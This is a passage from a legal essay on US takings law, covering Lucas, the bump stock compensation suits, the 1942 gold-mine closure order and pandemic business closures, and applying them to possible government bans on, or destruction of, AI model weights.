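The finding that the lots were worthless was almost certainly wrong. Lucas's own appraiser had never considered what the lots would sell for without houses. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in dissent that Lucas could still camp there, live in a trailer or sell the land to a neighbour. The law professor Louise Halper reported in *Why the Nuisance Knot Can't Undo the Takings Muddle* (1995) that a neighbour later offered $350,000 for one of the lots to preserve his view. But the state had not contested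 the finding when the Supreme Court was deciding whether to hear the case, so the majority accepted it. Justice David Souter wanted to dismiss the case rather than base a rule for total losses on such a doubtful finding.

### Scalia's objection to harm as a test

In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, held that a regulation that leaves land with no economically beneficial use is a taking, even if it serves an important public purpose. To the owner, such a loss is hard to distinguish from a seizure. Scalia also suspected that when governments order people to leave land in its natural state, they are sometimes getting a nature reserve without paying for it.

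South Carolina argued that it was preventing harm. Scalia thought a legislature could say that about almost any regulation. If a claim of harm were enough, he wrote, the test would be whether "the legislature has a stupid staff". A building ban can be described as preventing damage to the dunes or as giving the public the benefit of preserving them, and which description people choose depends on how much they value dunes compared with houses. The legislature had used both kinds of justification, citing protection from storms but also tourism and wildlife.

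Scalia's argument is a strong objection to trusting labels. In *Miller*, for example, felling cedars both prevented harm to orchards and benefited the orchard owners. But he went too far in treating the distinction between preventing harm and conferring a benefit as hopeless. Someone could describe a ban on dumping arsenic in a reservoir as conferring the benefit of clean water, and the case would still be easy. His argument shows only that courts shouldn't take the legislature's word that a law prevents harm.

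Scalia also distinguished the earlier cases, saying that in none of them had the owner alleged that a regulation wiped out the entire value of his land. Mugler could still use his building for something else, and Hadacheck could do the same with his land. Blackmun replied that the Court had never made the result depend on how much value was left, and that the margarine maker had alleged a complete loss of the property used in his business. Scalia could answer that he was talking only about land, but Blackmun's account of what the earlier judges thought they were deciding is more convincing.

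### What the government has to show

After *Lucas*, a state that makes land worthless by banning a use can avoid paying only if the owner never had a right to that use. The limit on the owner's rights has to "inhere in the title itself", through background principles of the state's property and nuisance law. A statute may spell out an existing limit, but the state must pay if the statute adds a new one. So the state has to show that a court could have stopped the use without the statute, in a lawsuit by the neighbours or by the state itself.

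Scalia gave two examples. The owner of a lakebed is owed nothing if the state refuses permission to fill it in because doing so would flood other people's land. A power company is owed nothing if the state orders it to remove a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault.

To decide whether a use was already unlawful, a court weighs how much harm it would do to public resources and neighbouring property, its value to society, its suitability for the location, and how easily the owner, the government or the neighbours could avoid the harm. If similar owners have long done the same thing, or the state still lets others do it, the use was probably lawful. But Scalia accepted that changed circumstances or new knowledge can turn a lawful use into a nuisance. His example of the nuclear plant depends on this, because the earthquake fault was always there but nobody knew about it.

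Because of that concession, the government does not need an old case about the same machine when it deals with new technology. It does need evidence of the danger and what Scalia called an "objectively reasonable application of relevant precedents". It cannot merely quote the legislature's findings or the maxim that people should use their property without injuring others.

A government can sometimes meet this test before any harm occurs. In *Rith Energy, Inc. v. United States* (1999), according to the Environmental Law Reporter, federal officials refused a surface mining permit because the mine would have cut into rock above an aquifer that supplied a town's drinking water. The Court of Federal Claims found no taking because state nuisance law could also have barred the mine. The court cited a state statute against water pollution, so the government did not have to rely on judge-made law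 alone.

An existing statute won't always defeat a takings claim, however. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), which the Congressional Research Service summarises, the Supreme Court held that an owner could bring a takings claim over wetland even though he had acquired it after the state restricted building there. If every statute became a background principle as soon as land changed hands, a state could avoid paying under *Lucas* by waiting until the land was sold or inherited.

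South Carolina failed the test when the case went back to the state's Supreme Court, which found no common-law basis for stopping Lucas from building his houses.

### Two footnotes that help the government

Scalia's background principles include more than nuisance law. In a footnote citing *Bowditch* and *Pacific Railroad*, he preserved the rule that nobody owes the owner for property destroyed in "actual necessity, to prevent the spreading of a fire", and extended it to "other grave threats to the lives and property of others". A government could quote the second phrase about a danger unrelated to fire or war. But Scalia did not need that phrase to decide a case about beach houses, and the government would still have to prove a real emergency.

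In another footnote, Scalia suggested that a general criminal ban that destroys the value of land without being aimed at land may never be a taking. His example was the alcohol ban in *Mugler*. If he was right, Mugler would still lose today even if his brewery had become worthless. That rule would help a legislature that outlawed a kind of AI model for everyone more than it would help officials who closed a single laboratory. But Scalia qualified the suggestion with "perhaps", so it is a weak basis for refusing to pay billions of dollars.

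### Nuisance law has always changed

Blackmun's best reply was that judges deciding whether something is a nuisance still have to decide whether it is harmful, which is the judgement Scalia thought too subjective for a legislature. Blackmun saw "nothing magical in the reasoning of judges long dead". He added that legislatures had been revising nuisance law for centuries. In 1827 a New York court upheld a ban on burials within the city, even though the owners could not use the land for anything else. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1892, as a Massachusetts judge, that the legislature "may move the line either way".

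Justice John Paul Stevens also dissented, arguing that the majority had frozen the common law. He warned that a state that banned asbestos cigarettes would have to be ready to pay for the losses. He also thought it arbitrary that an owner who loses 95% of a property's value might get nothing while one who loses all of it gets paid in full. Scalia replied that an owner who loses 95% can still sue under *Penn Central*. He admitted that judges have some leeway in reading old cases, but thought legislatures have much more in writing justifications for their own laws.

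Stevens's cigarette example is not very persuasive, because the total-loss rule protects land that has no remaining use, and the manufacturer could put its factory to another use. His general complaint is stronger, because people learn about new dangers, and a legislature can respond sooner than judges, who have to wait for a lawsuit. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who voted for Lucas but did not join Scalia's opinion, also thought nuisance law was too narrow for "a complex and interdependent society." He would have asked whether the regulation defeated the owner's reasonable expectations.

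Halper developed the historical criticism, writing that Scalia had "constitutionalized the wrong bit of doctrine" by leaving out legislatures. In her view, he treated a public nuisance as a private one on a larger scale, so that the state could stop only what a neighbour could have sued to stop. She traced this idea to the law professor Richard Epstein, who had argued for it in a brief in the case. But legislatures, she argued, had historically used the police power to choose between competing uses of land for the public good, even where no neighbour could have won a lawsuit.

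She is a little unfair to Scalia, because his test expressly includes the state's power to stop nuisances that affect the public generally. But the history supports her on the role of legislatures. Scalia conceded that early American practice largely failed to support his account of how people understood land ownership, and he called that practice irrelevant because the clause did not yet bind the states. This is awkward because his argument relied on a "historical compact".

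Legislatures can still outlaw uses that no court would have called a nuisance. The government has to pay if the ban leaves land with no economic use, unless Scalia was right that general criminal laws are exempt. If the land keeps some value, the owner has to win under *Penn Central* to be paid, and usually loses.

### Goods that a regulation makes worthless

Scalia thought owners of personal property (movable goods and other things besides land) should expect less protection. Because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely, such an owner ought to know that "new regulation might even render his property economically worthless", at least where the property's only productive use is to be sold or manufactured for sale. His example was a federal ban on selling eagle feathers.

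For an AI company, this may be the most damaging sentence in the opinion. Model weights are not land, and companies make money from them mainly by selling access. If the government banned commercial use of a model, the government's lawyers would quote Scalia and argue that the company should have anticipated the ban. The company could answer that it also uses the model for its own research and programming, so selling is not the only productive use. It could add that people who owned eagle feathers were allowed to keep them.

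The raisin program in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) was closer to confiscation. To support prices, the government required raisin handlers to set aside part of the crop for government use and fined those who refused. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking, because the duty to pay for what the government physically takes covers personal property as well as land. The government had to pay even though the growers were entitled to a share of any net proceeds from its sale of the raisins and could have avoided the scheme by growing something else. An AI company could use that last point if the government argued that the company had chosen to enter a regulated industry.

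Chief Justice John Roberts limited Scalia's remark in *Lucas* to regulation. People may expect new rules to reduce the value of their goods, but they don't expect the government to take the goods. So the government might be able to ban the sale of raisins without paying their owners, but it would have to pay for raisins it took.

### Background principles and physical takings

After *Horne*, the rule for physical takings seemed to require payment even when officials seize something that endangers the public. Roberts addressed this in *Cedar Point* (2021), after the dissenters warned that treating access to farms as a physical taking would threaten ordinary inspections. He wrote that the government takes nothing when it enforces a limit that existing law already placed on the owner. His examples included ordering an owner to end a nuisance and entering land in a case of public or private necessity.

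The exceptions that Scalia recognised for regulations therefore apply to physical takings too. However, Roberts was discussing a right to enter property, which may not include a right to destroy it. The government would have a stronger argument for destruction if it combined *Cedar Point* with Scalia's footnote on the fire cases.

Both decisions matter here because the government could interfere with model weights in several ways. If officials seized the only copies, *Horne* would apply almost directly. If they demanded a copy for their own use, the company could still sell access to its model, whereas a grower who hands over raisins can no longer sell them. The company would answer that much of a secret's value lies in keeping other people out, and would also cite *Monsanto* for that reason.

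An order to wipe the weights is harder to classify. The government would rely on *Lucas* and compare the order to a ban on using the weights, since it would not acquire the model. The company would rely on *Horne*, because it would no longer have the model. *Horne* does not settle the question, because the growers in that case had to hand over their raisins rather than destroy them. Even if a court treated the deletion as a physical taking, the company could still lose under *Cedar Point* if the government proved that the model was already a nuisance or that destroying it was necessary to avert an imminent disaster.

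## An order to destroy a lawful device: the bump stock ban

In 2018 the federal government ordered people to destroy their bump stocks, a gun accessory it had treated as legal for a decade, and offered them no money. Their lawsuits raise the question of whether the government owes anything when its order turns out to be illegal. Courts mostly avoided that question in the older cases.

A bump stock replaces a semi-automatic rifle's fixed shoulder stock with a sliding one. The recoil then moves the gun back and forth against the shooter's finger, so the rifle fires almost as fast as a machine gun.

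### The 2018 rule

On 1 October 2017 a gunman using rifles with bump stocks killed 58 people in Las Vegas and wounded about 500. Congress had banned the possession of machine guns in 1986, except those already lawfully owned. Federal law defined a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". Between 2008 and 2017 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) concluded in ten letters that various bump stocks did not meet this definition.

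After the shooting, President Donald Trump asked for a ban. On 26 December 2018 the Justice Department published a rule interpreting the 1986 statute to cover bump stocks. Owners had until 26 March 2019 to destroy them or leave them at an ATF office, and anyone who knowingly kept one after that risked prosecution. The ATF estimated that the public owned up to 520,000 bump stocks, worth more than $100 million.

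### From the police power to the owner's title

Two dealers and two individuals sued for compensation in *Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*. They said they had destroyed 74,995 bump stocks between them. Senior Judge Loren Smith of the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case in October 2019. He sympathised with the owners and thought a private party who had misled them in this way would have had to pay. But he held that the government does not take property for a "public use" when it uses the police power to prevent harm. He cited *Mugler* and worried that the owners' theory would make the government "regulate by purchase".

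A month earlier, Judge Kaplan (2019) had dismissed a similar suit, *McCutchen et al v. USA*, on much the same ground. She added that an order to destroy or surrender property was not a physical taking.

The Federal Circuit affirmed both dismissals in October 2021 but declined to adopt the police-power reasoning. In *McCutchen v. United States*, Judge Richard Taranto pointed out that the Supreme Court has described "public use" as reaching exactly as far as the police power, so if the government never had to pay when it used that power, it was hard to see when it ever would. The government's lawyers suggested limiting the exception to "core police powers" but did not define the term, and Taranto left the question open. The *Appendix* (2022) to the owners' Supreme Court petition reproduces the opinions.

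He decided the case on background principles instead. For the purposes of their claim, the owners had accepted that the rule interpreted the 1986 ban correctly. Every bump stock the rule covered was made after that ban took effect. If the ban covered the devices, their owners had never had a right to keep them, so the government took nothing by enforcing it. Taranto thought the result would be the same if the statute was ambiguous, because the owners had bought their devices subject to the risk that the ATF would choose the stricter of two reasonable readings. The ATF's letters didn't help the owners either, because the agency had warned in its handbook that classifications were "subject to change if later determined to be erroneous".

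This is hard on buyers who had relied on the responsible agency, but it at least identifies a limit on their title, which Smith's reasoning did not. Taranto also kept the holding narrow. The 1986 ban was very specific, defining machine guns by how they work. He distinguished it from broad legislation that only authorises an agency to regulate in future, which the Federal Circuit had held does not limit an owner's title. On that reasoning, a statute banning AI models with defined features before a company trained one would help the government far more than a general power to act against dangerous models.

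Judge Evan Wallach agreed that the owners should lose but wanted to rely on the police power. In the extract published by the Fed Circuit Blog (2021), he objected that Taranto was using a part of *Lucas* meant mainly for land, and might inadvertently extend its protections to "dangerous and unusual weapons". Taranto answered that any owner claiming a taking must first show a right to the property, whatever kind it is. Taranto was right about that, and Wallach did not resolve how to limit a police-power exception.

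### When the order itself is illegal

In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the assumption behind *McCutchen*. It held 6–3 that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun, because the trigger still has to function separately for each shot. The ATF had therefore exceeded its authority. Two weeks later, the Court also abolished Taranto's fallback, the doctrine that made judges defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

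*Cargill* meant that the 1986 ban had never limited the owners' right to their bump stocks, but it also gave the government a new defence. Under the authorised-acts rule, the United States is liable for a taking only if its officials had authority to do what they did. The rule protects Congress's control over spending by preventing officials from committing the treasury to paying for something Congress never approved.

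In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), a federal agency rented all of a building except the basement and used the basement anyway. Congress had appropriated a fixed sum as full compensation for the building, and the owners could not recover more. In *United States v. North American Transportation & Trading Co.* (1920), an army general took over a company's land under a power that Congress had given only to the Secretary of War. The government was not liable for what the general did before the Secretary approved it.

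If courts apply this rule strictly, bump stock owners lose their takings claims under either reading of the 1986 ban. If the ban covered the devices, the owners had no right to them. If it didn't, the ATF had no authority to order their destruction, so the order was not a taking by the United States. The same problem could arise if officials closed an AI laboratory without statutory authority.

### Darby and the meaning of "authorised"

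The Federal Circuit rejected the strict version of the rule in a case about evictions. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords from evicting many tenants who had not paid rent, to slow the spread of COVID-19. In August 2021 the Supreme Court let landlords resume evictions, finding them "virtually certain to succeed" in their argument that the CDC had exceeded its authority. Landlords then pursued compensation, and the government argued that an unauthorised order could not be a taking.

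In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), Judge Prost ruled for the landlords, with one of the three judges dissenting. She held that an official's illegal act can still count as authorised for Takings Clause purposes. An act is normally authorised if it falls within the normal scope of the official's job, for example when the official is trying in good faith to carry out a statute. It is normally unauthorised if it falls outside that scope or defies an express prohibition or another clear sign of what Congress wanted.

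The CDC met this test because preventing the spread of disease between states is one of its main functions. Its reading of the statute was wrong but not unreasonable, since three Supreme Court justices had found it persuasive. Congress had also extended the eviction ban by a month. Prost then held that the landlords had described a physical taking, because the order made them house tenants they were otherwise entitled to evict.

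In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), seven of ten judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit declined to rehear the case. Judge Timothy Dyk, who had dissented from Prost's ruling, dissented again. He cited more than a century of Supreme Court statements against her position, including one from 1941 that unauthorised takings "confer no right of recovery upon the injured citizen". Prost had distinguished the cases he relied on by saying that in each one Congress had given some explicit sign that it did not authorise the taking. That distinction fits *Hooe* well but is less convincing for *North American Transportation*, where Congress had merely given the power to someone else.

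Dyk also relied on *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), in which an English court held the king's messengers personally liable for entering a writer's house and seizing his belongings without lawful authority. This history supports him less than it seems to because, as he explained, Congress has since made federal employees immune from personal liability for torts committed within the scope of their jobs. People can sue the government instead, but not over discretionary policy decisions. Under his approach, landlords would therefore get no money from the officials or the government.

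Dyk thought owners should ask a court to stop an unauthorised act. An injunction can give a landlord back his flat, though not the lost rent, but it can't restore a bump stock that its owner has cut up. Owners had 90 days to comply with the rule, and the Supreme Court didn't strike it down until more than five years later. Prost's approach is much fairer for destroyed property, though Dyk's reading of the old cases is reasonable.

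Judge Raymond Chen agreed with Prost but asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), published by the National Apartment Association, reports that the government obtained extra time to seek review and then let the deadline of 3 November 2025 pass. The landlords could then pursue damages in the Court of Federal Claims. Dyk had warned that the total could exceed $50 billion, so the government has a strong reason to raise the issue again in another case.

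### The bump stock claims return

Smith reopened *Modern Sportsman* in September 2024, three months after *Cargill*. Slide Fire Solutions, once the sole American manufacturer of bump stocks, later joined the case along with its chief executive, Jeremiah Cottle. In March 2026 Smith ruled that Slide Fire owned about 73,000 of the bump stocks that one of the original dealers had claimed, because the dealer had been selling them on consignment. Slide Fire says it destroyed another 12,000 at its factory in Texas, and that the devices were worth between $350 and $1,200 each. That would put its loss between about $30 million and $100 million.

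In June 2026, Smith allowed most of Slide Fire's claims to proceed in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (Smith, 2026). The government argued that it had not physically taken anything, because it had only required owners to destroy or surrender their devices. Smith rejected this, as he had a year earlier in the original owners' case, where he compared the rule to the order in *Horne* that made growers give up raisins. He also rejected the argument that the rule merely clarified existing law. He found that the rule was authorised under *Darby*. The government did not argue otherwise, and had raised the issue of authorisation only in case the Federal Circuit agreed to rehear *Darby*.

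That concession probably didn't weaken the government's case much. Interpreting the machine-gun ban was part of the ATF's job, and Reason's *The 5th Circuit Says the ATF Exceeded Its Legal Authority* reported that several courts had accepted the agency's interpretation before *Cargill*. Congress extended the eviction ban but never the bump stock rule. However, Prost treated the extension as additional support rather than a requirement.

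Smith did not explain in 2026 why his 2019 police-power ruling no longer applied. The best explanation is that the *Mugler* passage he quoted in 2019 refers to uses declared harmful "by valid legislation", and after *Cargill* no valid federal law declared bump stocks harmful. The government could still raise the police power on appeal, since the Federal Circuit has never decided how far that power extends.

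Slide Fire also sued for an illegal exaction, meaning money the government illegally made someone pay. Smith dismissed this claim for the value of the bump stocks, because Slide Fire had lost goods rather than money, but allowed it for the cost of destroying them. According to Cottle, an ATF agent had said the agency "would not take possession of the bump stocks" and would supervise their destruction instead, so Slide Fire's spending had saved the government money.

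The boldest part of the ruling concerns Slide Fire's ten patents. Smith held that the Takings Clause protects patents and that the total-loss rule from *Lucas* can apply to intangible property. He allowed the claim even though the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024 and Slide Fire is selling bump stocks again, because the ATF had meant the ban to be permanent. If higher courts agree about intangible property, the ruling would help owners of AI model weights. But his reasoning about patents is weak. A patent lets its owner stop others from making an invention but doesn't give the owner a right to make it. During the ban, Slide Fire could still have sued anyone who copied its design, although nobody could lawfully sell the product.

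Smith has decided only that the claims can proceed. As of his June ruling, no bump stock owner had won compensation. He noted that Congress prevented this sort of dispute in 1986 by letting people keep the machine guns they already had, partly to avoid paying a large amount in compensation.

### Owners who can sell, alter or move the item

States have had more success with bans on large ammunition magazines. In 2018 the Third Circuit held that New Jersey's ban on magazines that hold more than ten rounds was not a taking. Owners could sell them to someone who was allowed to have them, or alter them to hold fewer rounds. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit rejected a takings challenge to California's ban in *Duncan v. Bonta* because owners there could likewise alter their magazines, sell them to a licensed dealer or take them out of the state. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, which opposes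 the ban, describes the choice as surrendering, permanently altering or destroying the magazines (NRA-ILA, 2025).

The options matter because an owner who can sell a magazine in Nevada keeps most of its value. The 2018 rule left bump stock owners with nothing to sell, since it applied nationwide and destroying the device meant reducing it to scrap. When the ATF reclassified an earlier device, the Akins Accelerator, in 2006, it let owners keep the device if they removed its internal spring. The Court of Federal Claims refused compensation on police-power grounds, but it could also have pointed out that the owners still had most of the device.

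But having options shouldn't by itself defeat a claim. Courts should ask how much value the options preserve. If the only buyers are dealers who know the owner has to sell, the price may be very low, and an altered magazine may be worth much less than the original. An owner also gains nothing from being allowed to destroy the property himself instead of handing it over.

The Fourth Circuit went further in *Maryland Shall Issue, Inc. v. Hogan* (2020), a challenge to Maryland's own bump stock ban. It found no taking because the state had not required owners to hand the devices to the government or anyone else. As Taranto noted, the state could not have won on his ground, because it passed its law after the owners bought the devices. The decision conflicts with Smith's view that an order to destroy or surrender property can be a physical taking.

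The California owners have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a state can make people give up lawfully acquired magazines without compensation. SCOTUSblog's *Duncan v. Bonta* page listed the petition as pending after the justices had rescheduled it for discussion ten times. The owners mainly argue that the ban violates the Second Amendment, and if the Court agreed, it would not need to decide the takings question.

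## Ordering a business to stop: the gold mines of 1942 and the closures of 2020

An order to stop work leaves a business with all its property but no way to earn money from it, whereas the ATF's rule left bump stock owners with scrap. Courts have usually refused to make the government pay businesses for this loss. The leading case concerns gold mines that the government closed during the Second World War.

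### Why the government closed the mines

In 1941 the United States was short of copper and other metals it needed for defence, and of the machinery to mine them. Gold was much less useful, so federal agencies gave gold mines the lowest priority for equipment. By March 1942 more than 200 gold mines had lost the right to buy scarce supplies and had to manage with what they already owned.

The copper mines then began to run out of skilled miners, because the army was drafting them and aircraft factories and shipyards paid better. In *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956), the Court of Claims described the argument this caused within the government. Some officials used old employment statistics to estimate that closing the gold mines would free several thousand underground miners. The mining experts at the War Production Board, which allocated scarce materials, expected far fewer,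 because some men would have to stay to keep the closed mines safe and many others were elderly or owned homes nearby. No agency could order a civilian to work in a copper mine. The army could furlough about 4,000 soldiers with mining experience, but was reluctant to while the gold mines were running, and it pressed the Board to close them.

On 8 October 1942 the Board issued Limitation Order L-208. It gave gold mines seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. The order exempted small mines. Wilful violators risked a fine or prison. According to McKinney (2018), gold mining was the only American industry the government ordered to close during the war.

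The order did little to help the copper mines. The Court of Claims found that no more than 100 gold miners moved to other mines and stayed for at least a year. The Board nevertheless kept the order in force until 30 June 1945, almost 33 months after issuing it.

### The owners win in the Court of Claims

The first owner to sue lost in 1950. In 1952 the Court of Claims let another company's case proceed because the company had given detailed reasons for calling the order arbitrary. By then many owners had missed the deadline to sue, so Congress gave them another year.

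In 1956 the court held, over two dissents, that six owners were entitled to compensation, and left the amount for later. It dismissed the claims of three others who had not shown they had enough supplies to keep mining if the order had not been issued. The government estimated it might owe $30 million to $60 million if the six won.

The preamble to L-208 gave the shortage of materials as the reason for closing the mines. The judges didn't believe this, because earlier orders had stopped gold mines from buying scarce supplies. The Board could have requisitioned the mines' equipment but never did, and at first it let the owners sell the equipment to anyone. The judges concluded that the Board had deprived the owners of the only profitable use of their mines in the "unfounded hope" that the miners would go to work elsewhere.

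The government's lawyers had argued that the authorised-acts rule barred the claim if the Board acted without good cause. Under that argument, the mine owners would lose whether or not the order was reasonable. Bump stock owners later faced the same problem.

One of the dissenting judges in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* reasoned differently. L-208 also banned the mines from using scarce materials, and the judge thought that this valid restriction would have closed them anyway, so that the clause ordering them to close made no difference.

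### The Supreme Court's reasons for paying nothing

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton began by noting that the government had not occupied the mines, used them or taken possession of their equipment, and had no need for the gold. It only wanted the mines to stop consuming equipment and labour that the war effort needed more.

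The U.S. Supreme Court had treated a coal mine differently in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). In 1943 the government took over the mine to avert a strike, flew the American flag over it and ran it for more than five months. All nine justices agreed that this was a taking, and the Court upheld an award of $2,241.26, the part of the company's $36,128.96 operating loss that the trial court attributed to the government.

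Burton also thought the wording of L-208 was unimportant, because a ban on using scarce equipment would have closed the gold mines just as surely. He saw no reason to call the order a taking merely because it told the owners to close. But the six owners had bought their equipment before the restrictions and had enough to keep mining, so forbidding them to use it would have needed as much justification as forbidding them to mine.

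Burton disagreed with the Court of Claims about the Board's motives. The record showed that officials wanted to free miners, but not that this was their only purpose, and they could lawfully consider how their orders would affect labour. Few miners had moved to the copper mines, but the officials had considered the matter carefully. Since Burton found the order reasonable, he did not have to decide whether an arbitrary one could be a taking. He noted in passing that the usual remedy for arbitrary action is an injunction.

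Burton's last reason was that the country had been at war. Citing *Mugler*, he wrote that losing the most profitable use of property is not necessarily a taking. He added that courts had been especially reluctant to order payment for wartime regulation, and he called temporary economic restrictions "insignificant when compared to the widespread uncompensated loss of life" in war.

The comparison between closing a mine and dying in battle is moving, but it does not address the owners' complaint that other businesses had not had to close. In the oil depot litigation, Judge Howell had cited military service as a burden that Congress spread by uniform rules.

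### Harlan's dissent

Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, as he would in *Armstrong* two years later. He thought the government had temporarily confiscated the mines, because the owners could not use them for anything else and the government had obtained all it wanted from them, which was idle mines and unemployed miners. If officials had taken possession of the mines and left them empty until the end of the war, the government would plainly have had to pay. Harlan saw no sense in making the owners' rights depend on whether the government "took the ceremonial step of planting the American flag".

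Harlan then distinguished the cases the majority relied on. Wartime controls on prices and rents applied across the country and let businesses keep trading, whereas L-208 closed a "small, singled-out category". When Congress banned the sale of liquor for drinking after the First World War, it gave owners more than seven months to sell their stock and still let them export it. *Caltex* concerned destruction by the army in a theatre of war. Harlan would also have made the government pay even if the Board had lacked authority to take the mines.

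Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented separately because he wanted the lower court to decide first whether Congress had promised in 1952 to pay the owners. Justices Black and Douglas, who had dissented in *Caltex*, did not dissent here.

Harlan was right that an owner loses the same amount whether soldiers guard an empty mine or a letter orders it to close. But his argument that the government got all it wanted would make every successful ban a taking, since Kansas also got all it wanted when Mugler stopped brewing. His better argument is that the government closed a lawful industry to use its workers elsewhere. Nobody suggested that gold mining injured the neighbours, so the owners were supplying something the public needed, much like the owners of requisitioned ships.

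### How long a closure can last

Burton mentioned that the restrictions were temporary but did not explain how much that mattered. The Court addressed the question directly in two later cases about land.

The first was about Lutherglen, a church campground in a canyon near Los Angeles. In 1977 a forest fire stripped the hills upstream, and the following February a storm flooded the canyon and destroyed the camp's buildings. Los Angeles County then banned construction there while it worked on a permanent rule. The church sued for money, saying it had lost all use of the land. California's courts refused to consider that claim, because under state law an owner could only ask a judge to strike down such a rule and could not collect money for the time it had already been in force.

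The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that limit in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that temporary takings that deny an owner all use of land are "not different in kind from permanent takings". He compared the church's loss with that of owners whose buildings the government had used for a few years during the Second World War. If a regulation takes property, the government can repeal it but must still compensate the owner for the time it was in effect.

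The ruling was narrow. Rehnquist assumed, without deciding, that the church had lost all use of its land. He also left open whether the county could avoid payment because the ban was a safety regulation, and he did not address ordinary delays in getting building permits. The church eventually lost in 1989, when a California appeals court held on remand that the ban was not a taking, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary.

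*First English* settled what the government owes after a temporary taking, but not when a temporary ban counts as one. The Court took up that question in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Runoff from new buildings was feeding algae in Lake Tahoe, and the agency halted construction on sensitive land for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Landowners argued that the total-loss rule from *Lucas* applied because they could not use their lots at all during that time.

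Justice John Paul Stevens, who had dissented in *First English*, wrote the majority opinion rejecting the claim. He reasoned that ownership of land lasts indefinitely, so a court must consider the whole of it, not just the months of the ban. Land that nobody may build on for 32 months still has value because buyers know the ban will end. Courts should therefore judge temporary bans under the *Penn Central* factors, with duration as one consideration among several. Stevens thought a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but he refused to set a one-year limit.

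Rehnquist dissented. He counted nearly six years during which the owners could not build, including the time under a court order and a later plan that followed the first two bans. He pointed out that the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years before the legislature changed it. A government could therefore avoid the total-loss rule by calling its ban temporary and renewing it.

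The majority's reasoning suits vacant land much better than it suits a business. According to the trial court, people who bought lots around Lake Tahoe waited an average of 25 years before building. A restaurant owes rent every month and may go bankrupt long before a closure ends. Gold stays in the ground, but a Senate committee report quoted in *Central Eureka* said that L-208 had damaged some mines, perhaps irreparably. An AI developer whose model would be obsolete within a year could make the same complaint about a pause. *Penn Central* at least lets a court take such losses into account.

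### The pandemic closures

In March 2020 states and cities began closing businesses they considered non-essential, to slow the spread of COVID-19. Most owners who sought compensation lost. Some claimed that the orders were physical takings because they could no longer use their premises. Others relied on the total-loss rule or the *Penn Central* factors, and a few invoked state emergency laws that promise payment when officials commandeer property.

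Pennsylvania's governor closed every business that was not "life-sustaining", and the challengers included a golf course. The state's Supreme Court ruled against the challengers within weeks, in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020). It relied on *Tahoe-Sierra*, holding that the owners had lost the use of their premises only temporarily. It also described protecting millions of people from disease as a classic use of the police power. The second reason is weaker because, as the Florida citrus cases show, a government can act for excellent public health or safety reasons and still owe the owner money.

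In *Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus* (2022), the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim from a Mississippi tanning salon that had closed for about seven weeks. The total-loss rule did not apply because the salon had not lost all economically beneficial use of its property. The closure was far shorter than the 32 months in *Tahoe-Sierra*, and the result would probably have been the same without an emergency.

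Owners who sued a state in federal court often lost before a judge considered whether there had been a taking. In *Skatemore, Inc. v. Whitmer* (2022), the Sixth Circuit dismissed claims by Michigan bowling alleys and skating rinks because the Eleventh Amendment generally protects states from suits for money in federal court. The owners could not rely on *Knick* because it concerned a town, and towns do not have the states' immunity.

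Some beachfront owners in Florida had more success challenging a closure. In April 2020 Walton County closed its beaches to everyone, including people who owned the sand behind their houses. In *Alford v. Walton County*, the Eleventh Circuit held that this was a physical taking, because the county kept the owners off their own land and its officers entered it to enforce the ban. The closure lasted only about a month, but even a short physical taking requires payment.

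The beach ruling can be reconciled with *Central Eureka* because L-208 let the mine owners stay on their property and maintain it, while Walton County excluded the beach owners altogether. A government that wants to avoid paying is therefore safer ordering a company to stop work than locking it out of its building. Harlan would have found that distinction too formal, and I think he would be right about a company that can do nothing useful inside the building.

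### Closures aimed at one firm

The pandemic orders also covered thousands of businesses at once. Someone who had to close a gym got some protection from infection because the bars and theatres had closed too. Officials who shut down half a town also face complaints from many people, which gives them a reason to reopen it. When they close a single company, its owner gets neither benefit and bears the whole cost of protecting everyone else, which is close to what Black described in *Armstrong*.

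North Carolina's Supreme Court considered a closure of this kind in *Kinsley v. Ace Speedway Racing* (2024). In 2020 the speedway held races before large crowds despite a limit of 25 people on outdoor gatherings, and its owner publicly criticised the governor's restrictions. The state's health secretary ordered the speedway to close. Its operators said the state had left other racetracks alone and singled them out because of the criticism. The court let them pursue claims that the state had enforced its rules selectively and had violated their right under the state constitution to enjoy the fruits of their labour. These were not takings claims, and the court had to assume that the operators' account was true. But the case shows that an owner whom officials have singled out may have arguments that the tanning salon lacked.

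Permanently closing one named firm would be even harder to defend with these precedents. The government could not argue under *Tahoe-Sierra* that the business would recover its value when the order ended. Under *Central Eureka*, the government can single out an industry, but Burton stressed that the restriction was temporary and the country was at war.

The firm could still lose. If it could sell its building or use it for another business, as Mugler could with his brewery, the total-loss rule would not apply and the firm would have to rely on *Penn Central*. The government could also close the firm permanently without paying if its business was already an unlawful nuisance.

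## Damage done by police: the courts divide over the exception

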